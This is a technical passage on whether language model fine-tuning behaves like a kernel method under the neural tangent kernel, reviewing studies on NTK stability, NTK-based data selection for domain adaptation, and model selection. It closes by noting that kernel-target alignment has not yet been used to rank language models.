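The kernel view has more support for language models than their size would suggest. In *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022) extended the NTK to Adam, the usual optimiser for these models, and tested it on 14 language tasks. Fine-tuning often behaved like a kernel method when they phrased the task as a prompt with a missing word. To classify a film review, for example, the model fills in the blank in "It was ___" with a word such as "great" or "terrible". The pretrained model can already predict to some extent which word fits, so its weights have less far to move. *Helpful or Harmful Data?* (2024) cites vision and language results in which kernel regression with the pretrained model's NTK performed about as well as fine-tuning.

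Fine-tuning can also be changed to make the approximation hold. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) adds a penalty that keeps the weights near their pretrained values, and gives an upper bound on the distance between the fine-tuned model and its linearised version. According to *Where You Backpropagate Matters* (2026), that work then uses the NTK's eigenvalues to predict performance and to decide which layers to tune. This predictor differs from alignment because eigenvalues alone do not depend on the labels.

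*Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tracked the NTK of two language models with about 8 billion parameters each, Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, during fine-tuning on financial text. The fine-tuning used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. The kernel's norm changed, but its cosine similarity to the initial kernel stayed above 0.99.

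Initial alignment can be misleading even if the kernel's cosine similarity to its starting value stays at 0.99. Suppose 99% of the kernel matrix's squared length stays fixed and the remaining 1% turns into something entirely different. The cosine is still 0.99, but the labels may lie in the part that changed. The theorem that Wang and colleagues prove doesn't rule this out. At a cosine of 0.99, it limits the error of the fixed-kernel approximation to about 14% of the kernel's norm times the size of the loss gradient. When most of the remaining error lies on weak eigenvectors, the update itself can be smaller than this limit.

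### Choosing data and models for language tasks

Wang and colleagues use the NTK to choose training examples, not models. They start with 1,000 examples from a specialised field such as medicine or law and want to add 9,000 useful ones from a general collection of 1.8 million. They first keep the candidates whose features are close to those of the specialised examples, then score each one by its average NTK value with those examples. The score is high when training on the candidate would change the model's outputs on the specialised examples.

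The exact kernel needs a separate gradient for every output, so they take one gradient of the sum of all outputs instead. This adds a cross term for every pair of different outputs. They argue that these terms are negligible because the gradients of different outputs have a similarity below 0.02. But with D outputs there are D − 1 times as many cross terms as exact ones, so their sum can still be significant unless they cancel.

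However accurate the approximation is, fine-tuning on the specialised examples plus the selected general ones raised average scores by 8.7 points for Llama3-8B-Instruct and 5.1 for Qwen3-8B, compared with 0.8 and 0.9 from the specialised examples alone. Part of that gain comes from having more data, since randomly chosen general examples also helped, but the selected examples consistently did better than those chosen by other methods. This is evidence that gradient similarity at the pretrained weights is informative at 8 billion parameters, but not evidence about alignment, because the score contains no label matrix and compares examples under one model.

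Work on choosing the language model itself has used methods other than alignment. *LENSLLM* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) builds an NTK-based model of how performance grows during fine-tuning and uses it to choose a language model, with up to 91.1% selection accuracy and up to 88.5% less computation. *TuneAhead* (2026) predicts how well a fine-tuning run will go from descriptions of the dataset and measurements from a short trial run. On 370 held-out runs of one 7-billion-parameter model, 95.1% of its predictions were within 3 percentage points of the true score. It does not compare pretrained models, but it does show how informative a brief period of training can be.

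None of these studies ranks language models by LFC, LGC or any other form of kernel-target alignment. The test would be straightforward for tasks with fixed answers, such as classifying reviews, because the label matrix is built the same way as for images. Open-ended tasks are harder because good answers to two different questions belong neither to the same class nor to different ones. Researchers would have to decide which answers count as similar before they could compute alignment.
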